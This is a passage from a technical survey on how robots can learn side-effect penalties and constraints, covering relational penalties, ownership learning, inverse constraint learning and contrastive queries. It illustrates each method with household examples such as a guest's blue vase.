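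A neural network that receives the scene as one long list can behave as if it had a separate weight for each object, even if the designer didn't intend this. If the vase always comes third in the list, the network can learn to respond to changes in that position. A function shared across objects can't learn to do this because it never receives an object's position in the list.

Li and Meng (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Relational Chains for Robot-Centered Smart Home*, took an intermediate approach. Their home robot gives each object its own dimension and learns which states of the house the occupant likes by observing when the occupant changes something. Because objects come and go, the robot groups objects whose states have varied together, and the reward depends on the groups. A new lamp that goes on and off with the old ones can join their group. An object unrelated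 to any group may need a new term in the reward, and a bowl that has only ever sat on the floor has never changed state, so the robot can't relate it to other objects.

### Relations between people and things

A *relational penalty* applies to any objects that have certain attributes or stand in certain relations, without naming particular objects. Ownership is a relation between a person and an object, so a penalty on interfering with other people's belongings could be:

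For any object x and any person p other than the user: if p owns x and the robot moved x, penalize.

The program tries every object in the house as x and every person as p. With the vase as x and the guest as p, both conditions hold, so the robot loses reward. If another guest brings an umbrella next week, the same rule protects it, but a penalty on the attribute "belongs to Ana" would not.

The rule's exact wording affects how the robot treats the glass bowl. If the user alone owns the bowl, no person p satisfies the rule, and the robot may move it. But if the user's partner is a joint owner, the partner satisfies the rule, and the robot loses reward for moving the household's own bowl. The designer can prevent this by adding "and the user does not own x". If two guests share a suitcase, a program that adds up every matching pair will apply the penalty twice for a single move, while one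 that checks only whether such a person exists will apply it once. The owner's reactions to the vase and the ball don't show which of these versions is right.

A simpler rule penalizes the robot for each object it breaks. The table compares four penalties, assuming that the user alone owns everything in the household.

| Penalty | Guest's blue glass vase falls and breaks | Household's glass bowl breaks | Household's plastic vase falls, unharmed | Robot moves a guest's book |
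|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per object, learned from the vase and ball | Penalty | None | None | None |
| Any vase that falls | Penalty | None | Penalty | None |
| Anything that breaks | Penalty | Penalty | None | None |
| Any guest's belongings that the robot moves | Penalty | None | None | Penalty |

The second row uses a category in place of a property. Many vases are fragile, but plastic ones aren't, and many fragile objects aren't vases. The third row avoids this problem without using fragility, because it depends on what happened to the object. The robot still needs to know about fragility to predict whether a collision would break something. If it wrongly predicts that the bowl won't break, it will drive through the bowl despite having the right penalty.

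### Allowing changes of class

*Whitelisting* (2018) applies a similar idea to every change in an object's class. The designer gives examples of acceptable changes, and the agent loses reward for all others. The agent keeps a probability for each class an object might belong to. Suppose it is 90% sure that an object is a bowl and, after a collision, would be 90% sure that it is a pile of shards. The penalty is proportional to the probability that moves from "bowl" to "shards", unless that change is on the list. The list is directional, so permission to turn shards into a bowl would not allow the reverse.

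The agent avoids breaking bowls without anyone having to object to a broken one. Each whitelist entry also covers every object of a class, unlike the permissions that Zhang and colleagues' robot collects.

In a test on 100 randomly generated levels, each a grid of up to 5 by 5 squares, an ordinary agent broke more than 80 objects. An agent with a whitelist broke none and finished every level when its simulated object recognition was reasonably reliable. With the noisiest recognition, it failed to finish about ten levels. The test varied the layouts and the recognition noise, so it shows little about how the agent would handle unfamiliar kinds of object.

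Whitelisting can't express the ownership rule, because a guest's vase is still a vase after the robot has carried it to another room. It also doesn't penalize erasing a hard drive with a magnet. The basic version penalizes changes no matter who causes them, so it can give the agent a reason to stop people from changing things.

A variant replaces the classes with a learned numerical description, z, of each object. If an action changes an object from z₁ to z₂, the penalty depends on the distance d to the nearest allowed change:

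minimum over allowed changes (z_start → z_end) of d(z₁, z_start) + d(z₂, z_end)

Extending each permission to similar objects lets spurious features affect which changes are allowed. Suppose the designer lets the robot crush clear plastic bottles for recycling. If the learned description places clear objects close together, smashing a clear glass bowl may count as close to an allowed change.

### Carrying a reward over to more objects

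A program can also learn the relational condition from demonstrations. Munzer, Piot and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains*, introduced the first inverse reinforcement learning method for this and tested it in a simulated world of blocks. The program described each state by the relations in it, such as "A is on B" or "A is clear" (nothing is on top of it). The expert stacked all the blocks in a tower in one task and put every block on the floor in the other.

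The program first learns a score q(s,a) that is highest for the actions the expert chose. It treats this score as the total future reward and works backwards to the reward for a single step:

r = q(s,a) − γ · max over b of q(s′,b)

Here s′ is the next state, b is any action available there, and γ discounts later rewards. Subtracting the best total reward obtainable after reaching s′ leaves the reward for the current step. The program then fits a decision tree to these rewards. The tree's tests are relations, so it works with any number of blocks.

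Munzer and colleagues trained the program on 15 demonstrations and 300 random single steps, then changed the number of blocks. The stacking reward carried over with almost no loss, but the unstacking reward did much worse. After training on unstacking with four blocks, the program had usually learned either a reward that was high when exactly four blocks were clear or one that was high when no block stood on another. These agree whenever there are four blocks, so the demonstrations gave no reason to prefer either, but the first is wrong with six.

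Mixing four-block and five-block demonstrations solved the problem, and the resulting reward worked with six blocks. A simplified reward learned from the same mixture worked with 15 blocks, which have about 66 trillion states, compared with 501 for five blocks. A planner that used the simplified reward reached the goal and stayed there in more than 95% of trials.

A household penalty could have the same flaw. If the training house contains three fragile things, "penalize if a fragile thing is broken" and "penalize if fewer than three fragile things are intact" agree on every state. In a house with five, the second would let the robot break two without losing reward. A relational vocabulary therefore keeps the penalty from depending on particular objects but makes new spurious features possible, such as counts.

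The relational description mostly explains the transfer between numbers of blocks. A program that used the same relations to copy the expert's actions, without learning a reward, transferred equally well. The learned reward had an advantage when Munzer and colleagues made one block immovable, because the agent could use it to work out a new way to build the tower.

Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020), in *Generalized Inverse Planning*, call a utility *lifted* if it refers to classes and relations rather than particular objects. In one experiment, a simulated agent watched a chief collect objects for a ritual in three stages. The chief took all five torches, then one or three of five bamboo canes, then four of five pieces of clay. The new environment had six of each. "Take all the torches" and "take five torches" both fit what the agent had seen, so it couldn't tell from the demonstrations alone whether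 to take five torches or all six.

The method searches for concepts in a language with terms for "all", "some" and "the number of", starting with the simplest. It keeps those that help distinguish the demonstrations from the program's own plans. With this language, both the new method and a standard inverse reinforcement learning method found the right concepts and applied them to the new quantities. Only the new method learned the order of the stages. When the agent could visit the stages in any order, its plans scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is the chief's order and −1 is the reverse.

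That ability could help with side effects that depend on order, such as opening a pet's cage before closing the front door. A penalty that depends only on the current state and action can't express that dependence on order unless the state includes the relevant history.

Xie and colleagues also taught a simulated agent to fold clothes from 15 human demonstrations. It folded unfamiliar clothes whose outlines had different numbers of edges and corners, although the paper shows this with pictures, not a success rate. In these experiments, as in Munzer and colleagues' blocks world, the program received the meanings of the objects and relations in advance. The results show how well a rule carries over once the robot has a correct description of the scene, but not whether it can get that description from a camera.

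### Learning a relation from labelled examples

Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, address the camera problem for nine spatial concepts, including "near", "above" and "upright". A person first labels a few hundred simulated scenes as examples of the concept or not. A small network learns the concept from the objects' exact positions, orientations and sizes, which the simulator provides, and then labels 80,000 more scenes. A second network then learns the concept from *point clouds*, the sets of surface points that a depth camera measures.

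A program supplied the labels in the experiments. With 500 labels, which an expert could give in about ten minutes, the second network classified at least 80% of the test scenes correctly for most concepts. A network trained directly on point clouds with the same number of labels did no better than guessing on the six concepts that depended on the objects' shapes and orientations.

Acting on a concept is a harder test than classifying scenes. When the program searched for the object position that scored highest on a learned concept, that position satisfied the true concept at least slightly more than half the time for most concepts. On a real robot arm, the networks found good positions for new objects, but they could fail when large parts of an object were hidden and the program separated the objects badly.

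A penalty could use "above" to stop a robot from carrying water over a laptop. Fragility and ownership are harder to teach this way because an object's shape and position don't determine them. A simulator could specify each object's material, and the second network might learn to recognize some materials. The simulator could also assign each object an owner, but the network couldn't reliably infer the owner from the point cloud.

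### Learning who owns what

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a system that learns who owns each object and what the robot may do with it. A rule such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any" means that the robot must not throw away anything that belongs to someone. Like the logical constraints that other programs learn from demonstrations, these rules forbid an action instead of penalizing it. If the robot is 75% sure that Alexis owns a wallet, the rule applies to the wallet with strength 0.75, and the robot obeys if that strength is above a threshold the user chooses.

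Tan and colleagues point out that a robot told "Don't, that's Casey's!" as it picks up a mug can learn that Casey owns the mug, that it must leave this mug alone, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. If people only forbid or allow actions on particular objects, the robot's program has to infer the reason. It starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything, then adds conditions that exclude the objects people have allowed. If a later permission contradicts a rule, the program adds an exception.

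In a simulation with 20 coloured blocks, three people owned five blocks each and nobody owned the other five. The correct rules forbade throwing away anything with an owner, picking up one particular person's blocks, and collecting red blocks. The table shows how many permissions and prohibitions the learned rules predicted correctly, averaged over the three actions and 100 trials.

| Share of permissions that the program received | Owners known | Owners uncertain |
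|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 25% | 78.7% | 76.1% |

Assuming that everything was allowed would have scored 58.3%. When the program was given the owners and at least half of the permissions, its rules generally had the same meaning as the correct ones. With less information, its rules tended to differ considerably in meaning from the correct ones, though they still predicted more than 76% of the permissions. As with the vase and the ball, many possible rules fit a few examples, and Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to this.

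The blocks without feedback came from the same arrangement as the others, so the experiment tested neither new kinds of object nor new owners. Colour was random, so it was not a consistent substitute for ownership. The experiment is good evidence that a program can learn ownership rules from a few examples, but weak evidence that it would resist a spurious feature.

The system can also infer ownership from a prohibition, using Bayes' rule:

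P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) · P(owned) / P(forbidden)

This can give the robot a false belief about an object when it misunderstands the reason for an objection. Suppose the robot's only rule is to leave guests' things alone, and it is 30% sure that a particular guest, the only one in the house, owns the glass bowl. It then expects a prohibition with probability 1 if the guest owns the bowl, and 0.3 overall. The owner tells it not to touch the bowl because the bowl might break. The formula gives 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, so the robot becomes certain that the guest owns the bowl. The program looks for a new rule only if more than 10% of the instructions conflict with its existing rules, so one such mistake among many correct predictions would not prompt it to consider fragility.

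### How colour gets back in

Sharing one function across objects excludes a penalty tied to one particular vase, but it doesn't eliminate any of the 57 rules that fit the vase and the ball, because they already apply to any object with the right attributes. A penalty based on "blue" still fits as well as one based on "fragile". Hwang and colleagues' networks relied on colour in some tasks even though size and colour were separate inputs.

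Sharing a penalty function across objects also spreads its mistakes. A wrong weight for one named object affects only that object, but a shared function that penalizes touching blue things produces 40 false penalties in a house with 40 harmless blue objects.

A rule that doesn't refer to colour can still depend on it indirectly. In a demonstration by Tan and colleagues, a person stopped a real robot from throwing away a red object by telling it, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot then left the other red objects alone, because it predicted that they belonged to the same person. The prediction was correct, but the robot's ownership predictor used colour, along with position and the time since each person last handled an object. After learning that the blue vase belongs to a guest, such a robot might decide that the blue plastic cup does too. Anyone who checked the rule would find only ownership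 in it, because the spurious feature is in the ownership predictor.

Object descriptions that a network learns from images are also likely to contain colour. Many such networks learn without labels to divide an image into *slots*, short lists of numbers that each describe roughly one object. *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (2025) tests a network that learns its slots by reconstructing the image. The slots have to retain a blue vase's colour to reconstruct it, but nothing in this training requires them to retain who owns the vase. Slots can help a penalty distinguish a blue vase from the blue wall behind it without making the penalty less likely to depend on blue.

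That study tests a simulated robot arm with irrelevant objects in new colours and sizes, and with new background colours. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) criticizes earlier work on slots for not testing such changes, and compares slots with descriptions of the whole image when the objects, distractors or backgrounds change. Both studies are about completing manipulation tasks, so they give only indirect evidence about penalties. A robot could ignore a distractor in an unfamiliar colour and still use colour to decide what it must not break. Tests on held-out object types would give more direct evidence.

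### Getting fragility from a model

A designer can also get the attributes from a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and produces text. *Agentic RAG-VLM* (2026) gives 12 household objects a fragility score for a simulated grasping test, from 0.0 for a wooden cube to 0.9 for a wine glass. If a designer multiplied these scores by 10 to set penalties, the penalty for breaking the wine glass would be 9, which would justify a detour of up to eight moves. If the model mistook a clear plastic bowl for glass and scored it 0.8, the robot would take an unnecessary detour of up to seven moves.

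Some evidence suggests that these models know enough to be useful. *Tactile-VLA* (2025) uses a vision-language model's general knowledge to choose how hard a robot should grip, such as gently for light, fragile objects. The paper reports strong generalization to objects outside the robot's training. However, it tests grip force rather than side-effect penalties, and a robot with touch sensors can get information that a penalty based on a camera image would lack.

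*PhysVista* (2026) tests vision-language models on real and AI-generated videos, with questions about physical states, how they change and whether events are plausible. The models were good at recognizing what a scene contained, but their physical understanding was incomplete. Such a model could recognize a plastic vase as a vase and then assume that it will break.

### Getting ownership from a history of use

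Pictures help even less with ownership, since two identical mugs can belong to different people. In *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026), a robot records who handles which objects over time, and a language model infers the owners from these records. On a synthetic log of one day in an office, the system answered every ownership question correctly. Its accuracy fell to 33% without the records of people using objects, and a plain language model given the database as text got none right.

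The perfect score assumed that the robot had recognized every person and object correctly. On three hours of sitcom footage, where the system had to recognize them itself, it answered 84.33% of 30 ownership questions correctly. Removing 40% of the detections lowered its accuracy only to 81.48%, but 50% identity swaps lowered it to 50.01%. A household robot that often confuses the guest with the owner could therefore protect the wrong things.

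People also use things they don't own. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) give GPT-4o each person's role in the household, a summary of who has used an object and how, and information about nearby and similar-looking objects. If several owners remain plausible, the program asks the residents. In a simulated home with 34 objects and three residents, it identified the exact set of owners 98.8% of the time.

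This figure includes what the program learned from the residents' answers, and the program could ask as many questions as there were objects. The figure therefore measures the whole system, not GPT-4o's ability to judge ownership alone. In one case, the program assigned the son's cup to the mother because its estimates for related objects had reinforced the mistake. Because the program uses similar-looking objects as evidence, the blue vase can also affect its estimate of who owns the blue cup.

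The program uses *conformal prediction* to select whom to consider, with a cut-off for the model's scores set from examples with known owners. Hashimoto and colleagues chose a cut-off meant to include the true owners at least 80% of the time. But the calibration uses only the highest score among an object's true owners, so for a shared object the 80% guarantee covers only the inclusion of at least one owner. If the user and a guest share a suitcase, the program could list the user and omit the guest, and a penalty on moving guests' belongings would then not apply to the suitcase.

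People can disagree about ownership even when they know all the facts. *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 108 people and 24 language-model configurations on 42 written scenarios with competing ownership claims. The models' answers were about as close to people's as people's were to each other's. But the models agreed with one another more than people did, and they divided ownership more evenly between the claimants. A language model may be a reasonable source for what people typically think, but it can't replace asking the particular owner about the objections the penalty should reflect.

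### Recognition errors in the penalty

The robot applies its penalty to its own description of the scene, so mistakes in that description become mistakes in the penalty. Suppose it detects the clear bowl 90% of the time, recognizes it as glass in 90% of those cases, and correctly predicts that it will break in 90% of the cases where it has done both. Even with a perfect rule, the robot will get the right penalty only about 73% of the time.

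A designer can reduce the harm by including the robot's uncertainty in the penalty. If the robot is 60% sure that a bowl is glass and the penalty for breaking glass is 10, the expected penalty is 6, which justifies a detour of up to five moves. Under a prohibition with a threshold, like those of Tan and colleagues, the robot would drive through the bowl if the threshold were 0.7 but refuse to, however long the detour, if it were 0.5. Neither approach helps if the robot fails to detect the bowl at all, because the sum then has no term for it.

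## Inferring prohibitions from demonstrations

If the owner walks round the blue vase when a shorter route leads straight through its spot, something on that route is probably off limits. *Inverse constraint learning* aims to identify what is forbidden. A program receives demonstrations and the task reward, such as −1 per step, and looks for higher-reward behaviour that the demonstrator avoided. From this it infers a *constraint*, which forbids certain states, actions or features outright. A designer can turn the constraint into a penalty by attaching a number to it. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates whatever its task. But experiments in this field mostly concern obstacles, speeds and forces, so they are indirect evidence about side-effect penalties.

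In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) divide the space of possible situations into cells and apply two rules. Every cell the demonstrator entered is safe, and every route to the same goal that scores better on the task's objective contains at least one unsafe cell. If a better-scoring route has nine cells that the demonstrator never entered, any non-empty subset of the nine could be unsafe, which leaves 511 possibilities.

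### Maximum-likelihood constraint inference

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank such possibilities by how well they explain the demonstrations. They assume that the demonstrator usually takes good routes and sometimes worse ones. The probability of a route ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z

Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted routes. A constraint removes some routes, which makes Z smaller and the remaining routes more probable. The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible without removing any route the demonstrator took.

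Suppose a room is a 3-by-3 grid. The owner starts in the middle of the left side and wants to reach the middle of the right side. A blue vase stands on a small rug in the centre square. We allow only routes of at most four moves that never enter a square twice, which leaves seven. One goes straight through the centre in two moves, and the other six take four. Four of those six also cross the centre, one passes above it and one passes below it. The owner takes the route above the centre.

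With no constraint, the owner's detour has a probability of 7.5%. Forbidding the centre square leaves only two routes, which are equally long, so the probability rises to 50%. But "avoid vases", "avoid blue", "avoid the rug" and "avoid this square" all remove the same five routes. The detour is therefore equally likely under each of them, and seeing the owner repeat it doesn't show which one is right.

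Now suppose the rug also covers the square below the centre:

| Constraint | Routes left | Probability of the owner's route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7.5% |
| Avoid vases, blue or the centre square | 2 | 50% |
| Avoid the rug | 1 | 100% |

The method now ranks "avoid the rug" higher because that prohibition rules out more of the routes the owner didn't take. After five walks above the vase, it favours the rug by 2⁵ = 32 to 1. This is sound if the owner chooses at random between equally short routes, but if the owner always walks on that side from habit, the five walks are no evidence about the rug. As with the size principle, a wrong assumption about how the examples arose produces unjustified confidence, though here the learner forbids too much.

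Taken to its limit, this preference forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only constraints on a single state, action or feature. They add these one at a time, each time choosing the one that rules out the most remaining probability, and stop when the next would barely improve the fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a penalty on the size of the constraint set in the objective, which has a similar effect.

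On a simulated 9-by-9 grid with green and blue features, the method correctly found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because demonstrators heading for the bottom-right corner would not have moved that way even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very lenient stopping rule, the method could fit the data closely even when many of the constraints it inferred were false.

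In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle but also marked three squares outside it as forbidden. The method considered only locations, so this test couldn't show whether it would choose the right feature.

The method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so an owner who bumps into a vase once rules out "avoid vases". It also does not distinguish what is forbidden from what is impossible. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a speed limit keeps a car below 100 km/h and a weak engine keeps it from accelerating hard. In a home, the method could learn from an owner who walks around a heavy table that going under it is prohibited, though the owner may not mind a robot vacuum cleaner doing so.

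### Demonstrations of several tasks

Demonstrations of different tasks in the same place can reduce the overreach. Kim and colleagues alternate between finding the best behaviour for each task under the current constraint and finding a constraint that penalizes this behaviour as much as possible relative to the expert's. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where the robot could pass through walls but was penalized for it. A network trained on one task learned spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training one network on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze, but training ten networks separately and combining their outputs did not.

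The extra tasks helped because they took the expert through more of the maze, but they can't distinguish two constraints that differ only in places no expert visits. Kim and colleagues show that identifying a constraint everywhere could require as many independent expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 36 in the 3-by-3 room with four moves. They argue that a robot rarely needs to identify the constraint everywhere, because enough demonstrations can make it safe on average if new tasks resemble the old ones.

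Many methods also need either exploration, which can mean breaking things, or recordings of unsafe behaviour. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids both. Its program learns from safe demonstrations how the robot moves, then simulates nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward and treats it as evidence of what is forbidden. In simulated control tasks, this recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from recordings. In the vase example, however, the simulated behaviour would be the straight route through the centre square, which still doesn't show whether the owner minded the vase, the colour or the rug.

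### States from which failure is inevitable

Even ideal demonstrations can lead to a different constraint from the one the demonstrator had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *failure set*, where the failure has already happened, from the *backward reachable tube*, which contains every state from which failure is inevitable. The paper proves that, under idealized conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the tube.

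Suppose a robot drives towards a vase in a corridor too narrow for it to swerve. At speed v and with maximum braking a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 1 m/s, a robot with weak brakes (0.5 m/s²) needs 1 metre. If it is still moving at 1 m/s half a metre from the vase, it hasn't hit the vase yet but can no longer avoid it. A careful driver never lets this happen, so the demonstrations contain neither these states nor collisions. A program can't determine from their absence whether the driver objected to the collisions or to the states that lead to them.

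The proof follows the same reasoning. A driver who avoids the failure set and one who avoids the whole tube have the same best policies. The program trains a classifier to distinguish the states that an unconstrained agent visits from those that the expert visits. Its ideal output for a state s is

c(s) = log(ρ_agent(s) / ρ_expert(s))

where ρ is how often each of them visits s. This is infinite wherever the agent goes and the expert never does. The proof assumes that the expert acts randomly enough to visit every safe state sometimes, so only the tube is left. Real demonstrators leave many safe places unvisited, and the program may forbid those as well.

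Qadri and colleagues checked the result with a simulated car and a round obstacle, using about 200 start-goal pairs. They trained one constraint on demonstrations from an agile car and another on demonstrations from a car that was worse at turning and changing speed. Both learned constraints resembled the tubes that a standard solver computed. The agile car's tube was close to the obstacle, while the less agile car's extended further beyond it. Tests with agile robots can therefore make it seem that the method recovers the true constraint.

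The difference matters when a designer moves the constraint to a robot with different brakes. Suppose the new robot can brake at 2 m/s² and so stops from 1 m/s in 25 cm. The old constraint still forbids it from moving at 1 m/s half a metre from the vase. This is a false penalty, since the owner objected to that speed only because of the first robot's brakes.

In the other direction, the outcome depends on how the robot uses the constraint. A constraint learned from the strong-braked robot forbids 1 m/s only within 25 cm of the vase. If the weak-braked robot plans ahead with an accurate model of its own brakes, it will start braking a metre away. If it uses the constraint only as a last-moment check, it will start braking 25 cm from the vase and hit it at about 0.87 m/s. If the stronger robot's tube lies inside the weaker one's, as Qadri and colleagues assume, the constraint shouldn't make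 the weaker robot overcautious, because a robot that stays out of the larger tube is already outside the smaller one. They nevertheless expect some such transfers to have that effect.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. They haven't tested this. The learned constraint also depends on who gives the demonstrations. A person on foot can stop almost at once, so the forbidden region should end close to the vase, whereas demonstrations from a person steering a heavy robot by remote control also reflect the robot's braking distance.

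### Moving a constraint to new objects and places

An inferred constraint can also mistakenly include parts of the demonstrator's task. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) addresses this with *transferable constraint learning* (TCL). TCL learns one overall reward from the demonstrations and splits it into a task reward and a remainder, which it treats as the constraint. The designer defines a family of possible task rewards, and TCL chooses the one that explains as much of the behaviour as possible.

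In the main simulation, a tray had to carry an object to a goal without letting it tilt by more than 15°. Jang and colleagues trained on 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then tested in 6,000 environments that included two new objects. TCL succeeded up to 89.1% of the time, while the success rates of three other methods fell sharply with the new objects. In a separate reaching task, the constraints learned by the other methods correlated strongly with the true task reward, while those learned by TCL hardly correlated with it. A real robot arm trained with the bar also carried a T-shaped object. This is evidence that TCL transfers to object types it was not trained on, but the program received the object's angle directly and no misleading feature such as colour.

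*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns constraints that depend on order, such as "keep out of the blue area until you have reached the green one". Its method, inverse logic-constraint learning, searches for a logical formula that is satisfied by every demonstration and violated by as many of the learner's own earlier trajectories as possible. It favours short formulas. A second program then learns to do the task while obeying the formula, and the two steps alternate.

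The two navigation tasks had 20 demonstrations each, and the other tasks had 100. Cho and colleagues then trained new policies with the learned constraints in new environments, many of them randomly generated. The last column covers only runs that obeyed an example of a learned formula, so it measures errors in the formula itself.

| Task | True constraint | Change in the new environments | Violations despite obeying the formula |
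|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | Larger area, different regions | 1.3% |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | Larger area, different regions | 18.5% |
| Wiping | Press on the surface between two points only | Different curves | 0% |
| Inserting a peg | Keep the peg in contact with the hole and gripper at set stages | Holes tilted by 45° or 90°, not at most 10° | 11.2% |

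Three of the five baselines learn constraints on single states and actions: TCL, the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues, and the neural-network method of *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The other two, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL, imitate demonstrations by dividing them into stages. ILCL had the lowest violation rate in every training environment. In the first navigation task, its rate was 32.5%, 50.4% lower than that of Hier-AIRL, the best baseline there.

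In the new environments, every baseline violated the true constraint in more than 85.9% of runs, except Hier-AIRL in the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start. ILCL again had the lowest rates, but it still violated the constraint in 63.3% of runs on the peg task. A run counts as a violation if it breaks the constraint at any moment, and the typical violation was small. Cho and colleagues also attribute the violations to how their second program trades off the constraint against reward, which is consistent with the much lower violation rate among runs that obeyed the formula.

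Every method received the same features, all related to the true constraint, such as the distance to the nearest red region. The results are therefore good evidence that a formula about order, which a constraint on single states can't express, can carry over to a new layout. They provide almost no evidence about whether ILCL would use fragility rather than colour if it received both features.

### Demonstrations that separate the explanations

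A detour shows that at least one thing on the shorter route is forbidden. Walking straight through a place shows that everything there is allowed, at least in that combination. The second kind of demonstration is much more informative, as the small room shows:

| Demonstration | Avoid vases | Avoid blue | Avoid the rug | Avoid this square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another detour round the same vase | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
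| Crossing the centre after someone has moved the vase | Possible | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Walking over a blue mat elsewhere | Possible | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| A detour round a clear vase on bare floor | Favoured | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The last detour doesn't rule anything out, because the owner might avoid blue things and also have a separate reason to avoid the second spot. If the second room has the same layout, "avoid vases" makes the new detour about 6.7 times as likely as "avoid blue" alone does. "Avoid blue and avoid the second square" makes it just as likely as "avoid vases" does, so only a penalty for extra constraints favours "avoid vases". The detour is still useful, because a narrower rule such as "avoid blue vases" fits both walks in the table but can't explain a detour round a clear vase.

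A program can request informative demonstrations. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) chooses start and goal positions so that the best route should touch the part of the constraint that the program is least sure about. In simulations of a wheeled vehicle and a quadcopter, and on a real robot arm, this recovered constraints more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random. Those experiments tested how well the method learns the shape of forbidden regions. For the vase, the designer would instead have to choose routes that separate features, for example by placing the blue mat on the owner's shortest way to the door.

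Some explanations of why a person avoids an object are hard to tell apart by watching people walk. To show that only fragile things matter, the owner would have to knock over a plastic vase, but people walk around plastic vases too, if only to avoid tripping. A remark from the owner during the demonstration could settle which explanation is right.

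## Asking questions that show which feature a person objects to

A *contrastive query* is a question about two cases that differ in one or a few chosen features, asked to find out which features matter to the owner. The owner can answer from a description or a picture, so the robot doesn't have to break anything. The question can also cover cases that nobody would act out, such as knocking over a plastic vase to show that it is harmless.

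### Removing one attribute at a time

The designer starts from a case the owner has already objected to, then describes new cases that each lack one of its attributes. The example of the guest's fragile blue vase on a table gives five new cases. The table lists how three different owners would answer the question "Would you mind if the robot knocked this over?"

| Attribute removed | New case | Minds if fragile | Minds if fragile and a guest's | Minds if fragile or a guest's |
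|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | Guest's blue plastic vase on a table | No | No | Yes |
| Blue | Guest's clear glass vase on a table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A guest's | Household's blue glass vase on a table | Yes | No | Yes |
| On a table | Guest's blue glass vase on the floor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A vase | Guest's blue glass bowl on a table | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the owner's rule requires all the attributes it mentions, removing an attribute ends the objection exactly when the rule mentions it. Five answers, one per attribute, therefore identify which of the 31 "and" rules the owner holds. Four yes-or-no answers would not be enough, because they have only 16 possible combinations.

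If the owner still objects in all five cases, every "and" rule is wrong. The "or" rules with at least two attributes remain possible, because each new case still has at least one of the rule's attributes. There are 31 − 5 = 26 of these. To separate them, the designer needs objects with only one attribute each, such as the household's clear glass bowl on the floor (only fragile) or its blue plastic cup on the floor (only blue). The owner will object to each one exactly when the rule mentions its attribute, so the designer needs at most five more questions.

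The real rule may be on neither list. Suppose the owner minds if a thing is fragile and also either blue or a guest's. This owner stops objecting only when fragility is removed, and so gives the same five answers as an owner who minds about anything fragile. A sixth question can distinguish the two owners by describing an object that has only the attributes that seemed to matter in the first five answers, here the clear glass bowl.

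If the owner objects to the bowl too, the rule must be "fragile", provided that adding an attribute never removes an objection. The owner must then object to everything fragile and, having accepted the plastic vase, which has all the other attributes, must accept everything that isn't fragile. The same argument works for any "and" rule. Six questions can therefore confirm an "and" rule and exclude every other rule among the 7,579 that fit the vase and the ball and meet this condition.

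### Which question to ask first

A yes-or-no question is most informative when both answers are equally likely. If the owner will object with probability p, and answers without error, the answer provides

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely rules. The next table treats all the rules as equally likely and shows how many of them penalize an object with a given number of the five attributes, with the information from asking about it in brackets.

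| Attributes the object has | 31 "and" rules | 31 "or" rules | All 57 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 (0.21 bits) | 16 (1.00 bits) | 16 (0.86 bits) |
| Two | 3 (0.46 bits) | 24 (0.77 bits) | 25 (0.99 bits) |
| Three | 7 (0.77 bits) | 28 (0.46 bits) | 32 (0.99 bits) |
| Four | 15 (1.00 bits) | 30 (0.21 bits) | 41 (0.86 bits) |

Asking about an object with one attribute removed is the best opening question if only "and" rules are possible, but the worst if only "or" rules are. If all 57 rules are possible, the designer should start by asking about an object that has two or three of the attributes, such as a guest's clear glass bowl on the floor.

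A designer who is confident that only one attribute matters can do better still. Asking about an object with two of the five attributes leaves two or three candidates, so three questions are always enough, whereas removing attributes one at a time can take four. The best question also depends on the designer's prior beliefs. If the designer thinks there is a 60% chance that fragility is the one reason and a 10% chance for each other attribute, asking about the clear bowl provides 0.97 bits of information, while removing blue from the vase provides only 0.47.

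Learning more about the rule isn't always useful, since the robot may take the same route under two different rules. The minimax-regret questions about carpets and boxes, by contrast, were chosen for the detours their answers could help the robot avoid.

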